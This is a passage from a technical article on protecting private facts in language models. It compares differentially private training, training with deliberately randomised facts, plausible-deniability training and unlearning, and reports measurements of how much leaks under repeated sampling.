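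| GPT-J 6B, fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J 6B, fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma3-1B, ordinary training | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| VaultGemma, trained with ε = 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, from 2019 | 27.7% | 39.1% |

On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which is older than all the articles. VaultGemma and Gemma3-1B had different training data, so the comparison between them isn't perfect. But Gemma2-2B, which shares VaultGemma's data and is about twice its size, scored 50.3%, so the difference in data probably doesn't explain the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma3-1B.

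The noise spreads the model's probability over more tokens, somewhat like a higher temperature does. Unlike temperature, it can also change which token ranks first. In Case A, this could move the true number from first place to somewhere among millions of others.

Another test measured how often a model must see a fact to learn it. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances.

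In theory, a fact repeated 60 times has almost no protection at an epsilon of 13. In this small experiment, with five facts at each frequency, the facts repeated 60 times were still safe. Differentially private training may therefore protect repeated phone numbers much better than it guarantees, but that can't be relied on for a larger model.

The false answers also tend to repeat. Ramesh and colleagues generated several articles per topic, grouped similar claims and measured the share of false-claim groups that appeared in at least two articles. On science topics, the share was 23.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 26.1% with private fine-tuning at an epsilon of 16 and 28.5% at an epsilon of 8. On AI topics, the differences were smaller and less regular, with shares of 24.8%, 26.1% and 25.3% in the same order. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the private models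 repeatedly described a video game.

The excess is modest, and noise may not be the direct cause. A model fine-tuned without noise on other Wikipedia articles repeated 26.7% of its false claims on science topics, so models may just repeat themselves on unfamiliar subjects. Whatever the cause, a private model could produce something like Case B, where voting returns a stock false number.

The noise in training, rather than that false number, protects the person, because it kept the model from learning the true number. The model then made up a number to fill the gap. If the developer taught it to say "I don't know" instead, using no private data, the privacy guarantee would still hold, because post-processing doesn't weaken it. Removing the false numbers from an ordinary model in Case A would leave the true one exposed. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes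 the same side effect in systems that look up documents, where noise makes the retrieved text less useful and so raises the risk of hallucination.

### False facts put in on purpose

False answers would protect private facts if the developer randomised those facts before training. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the developer could flip the two coins once for each patient and train only on the result. A quarter of the diagnoses would be false, and the privacy loss could never exceed 1.10, however often anyone asked. The developer would have to use the same result in every copy of the record and remove any other text that revealed the diagnosis.

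For phone numbers, the same protection would leave about three true numbers in every ten million, so the developer might as well delete them. Even for diagnoses, the training data would state that some healthy people are ill, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate.

*Deep Learning with Plausible Deniability* (Bao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds deniability into the training process instead. Training normally updates a model's weights after each small batch of examples. The paper's method, PD-SGD, probabilistically rejects an update if the batch behind it can't be plausibly denied. As with plausible deniability for artificial records, which co-author Bindschaedler helped define, one person's data should not be the only good explanation for the output.

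Bao and colleagues prove that this defence reduces leakage from individual examples, and report that it balances privacy and accuracy better than existing defences. The rejected updates never reach the weights, so repeated questions can't recover them. But the defence makes the update deniable without requiring the model's answers to be false, and a fact that many people's records support can still reach the weights.

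### Making a model forget

In unlearning, the developer takes a model that has memorised some data and trains it further so that it behaves as if it had never seen that data, while keeping its other abilities. The change is fixed in the weights, but the developer doesn't know how much of the private fact is left, and ordinary sampling may still reveal it.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested this with repeated questions. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers, which is coverage if each answer either gives the fact away or doesn't. They collected 200 answers per question and calculated the average over all possible sets of k. If c of n answers reveal the fact, the estimate is

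1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 4 of 200 answers reveal it, the estimate is 2% for one answer and 79% for 64.

One test asked a small Llama model about invented authors it had learned about and then "forgotten". A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows the average estimate over all questions, with temperature and top-p both set to 1.

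| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| After unlearning with NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| After unlearning with RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Trained without these facts | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. NPO, which trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers, had a leakage score of 74.5%. But a model that never saw the facts scored 62.2%, so most of NPO's score could come from guessing. For example, one question is about the subject of an author's books, and "leadership" is not hard to guess in 128 attempts. The 12-point difference is better evidence of incomplete forgetting. BLUR-NPO did not leak more than the model that never saw the facts.

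Some answers are harder to explain as guesses. One question asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. With top-p at 0.2, even the most revealing of the NPO model's 128 answers named the wrong person. With top-p at 1, at least one answer gave the right full name, Moshe Ben-David. In general, a top-p of 0.2 kept leakage almost flat as the number of answers grew, even at a temperature of 1. A provider that controls top-p could therefore hide much of what unlearning leaves behind, in a similar way to greedy decoding.

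Rewording a question can also weaken the protection. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* that unlearning with NPO removed 71.9% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on direct questions, but only 31.4% on questions it could answer by elimination. Elimination leaves fewer possible answers, so guessing probably accounts for some of the difference. The facts tested were general knowledge, but a model that won't state someone's diagnosis might likewise name the clinic that treats them.

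RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly asks the model the same questions during training, finds the answers that still leak and trains the model to forget these too. It worked very well on the invented authors, and the model's answers to other questions didn't get worse. On news articles, the score, which measures word overlap with the true answer, still reached 0.50 after 16 answers, compared with 0.77 for NPO.

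Even the best result comes without a guarantee. If a model reveals a fact in one answer in a thousand, a test of 200 answers will miss it 82% of the time, while an attacker who collects 500 answers will see it 39% of the time.

RULE's low figures also raise a privacy problem. A model that never saw the facts gave the right answer 16.9% of the time, while the RULE model gave it 0.1% of the time. Privacy loss counts decreases in an answer's frequency as well as increases, so an answer that is much too rare is also evidence. This hardly matters for a phone number, since nobody would notice that one number in ten million never comes up. But in Case C, comparable names get a "yes" 55% of the time, so if the model never says "yes" about one person, an attacker may reasonably suspect that somebody had that answer removed.
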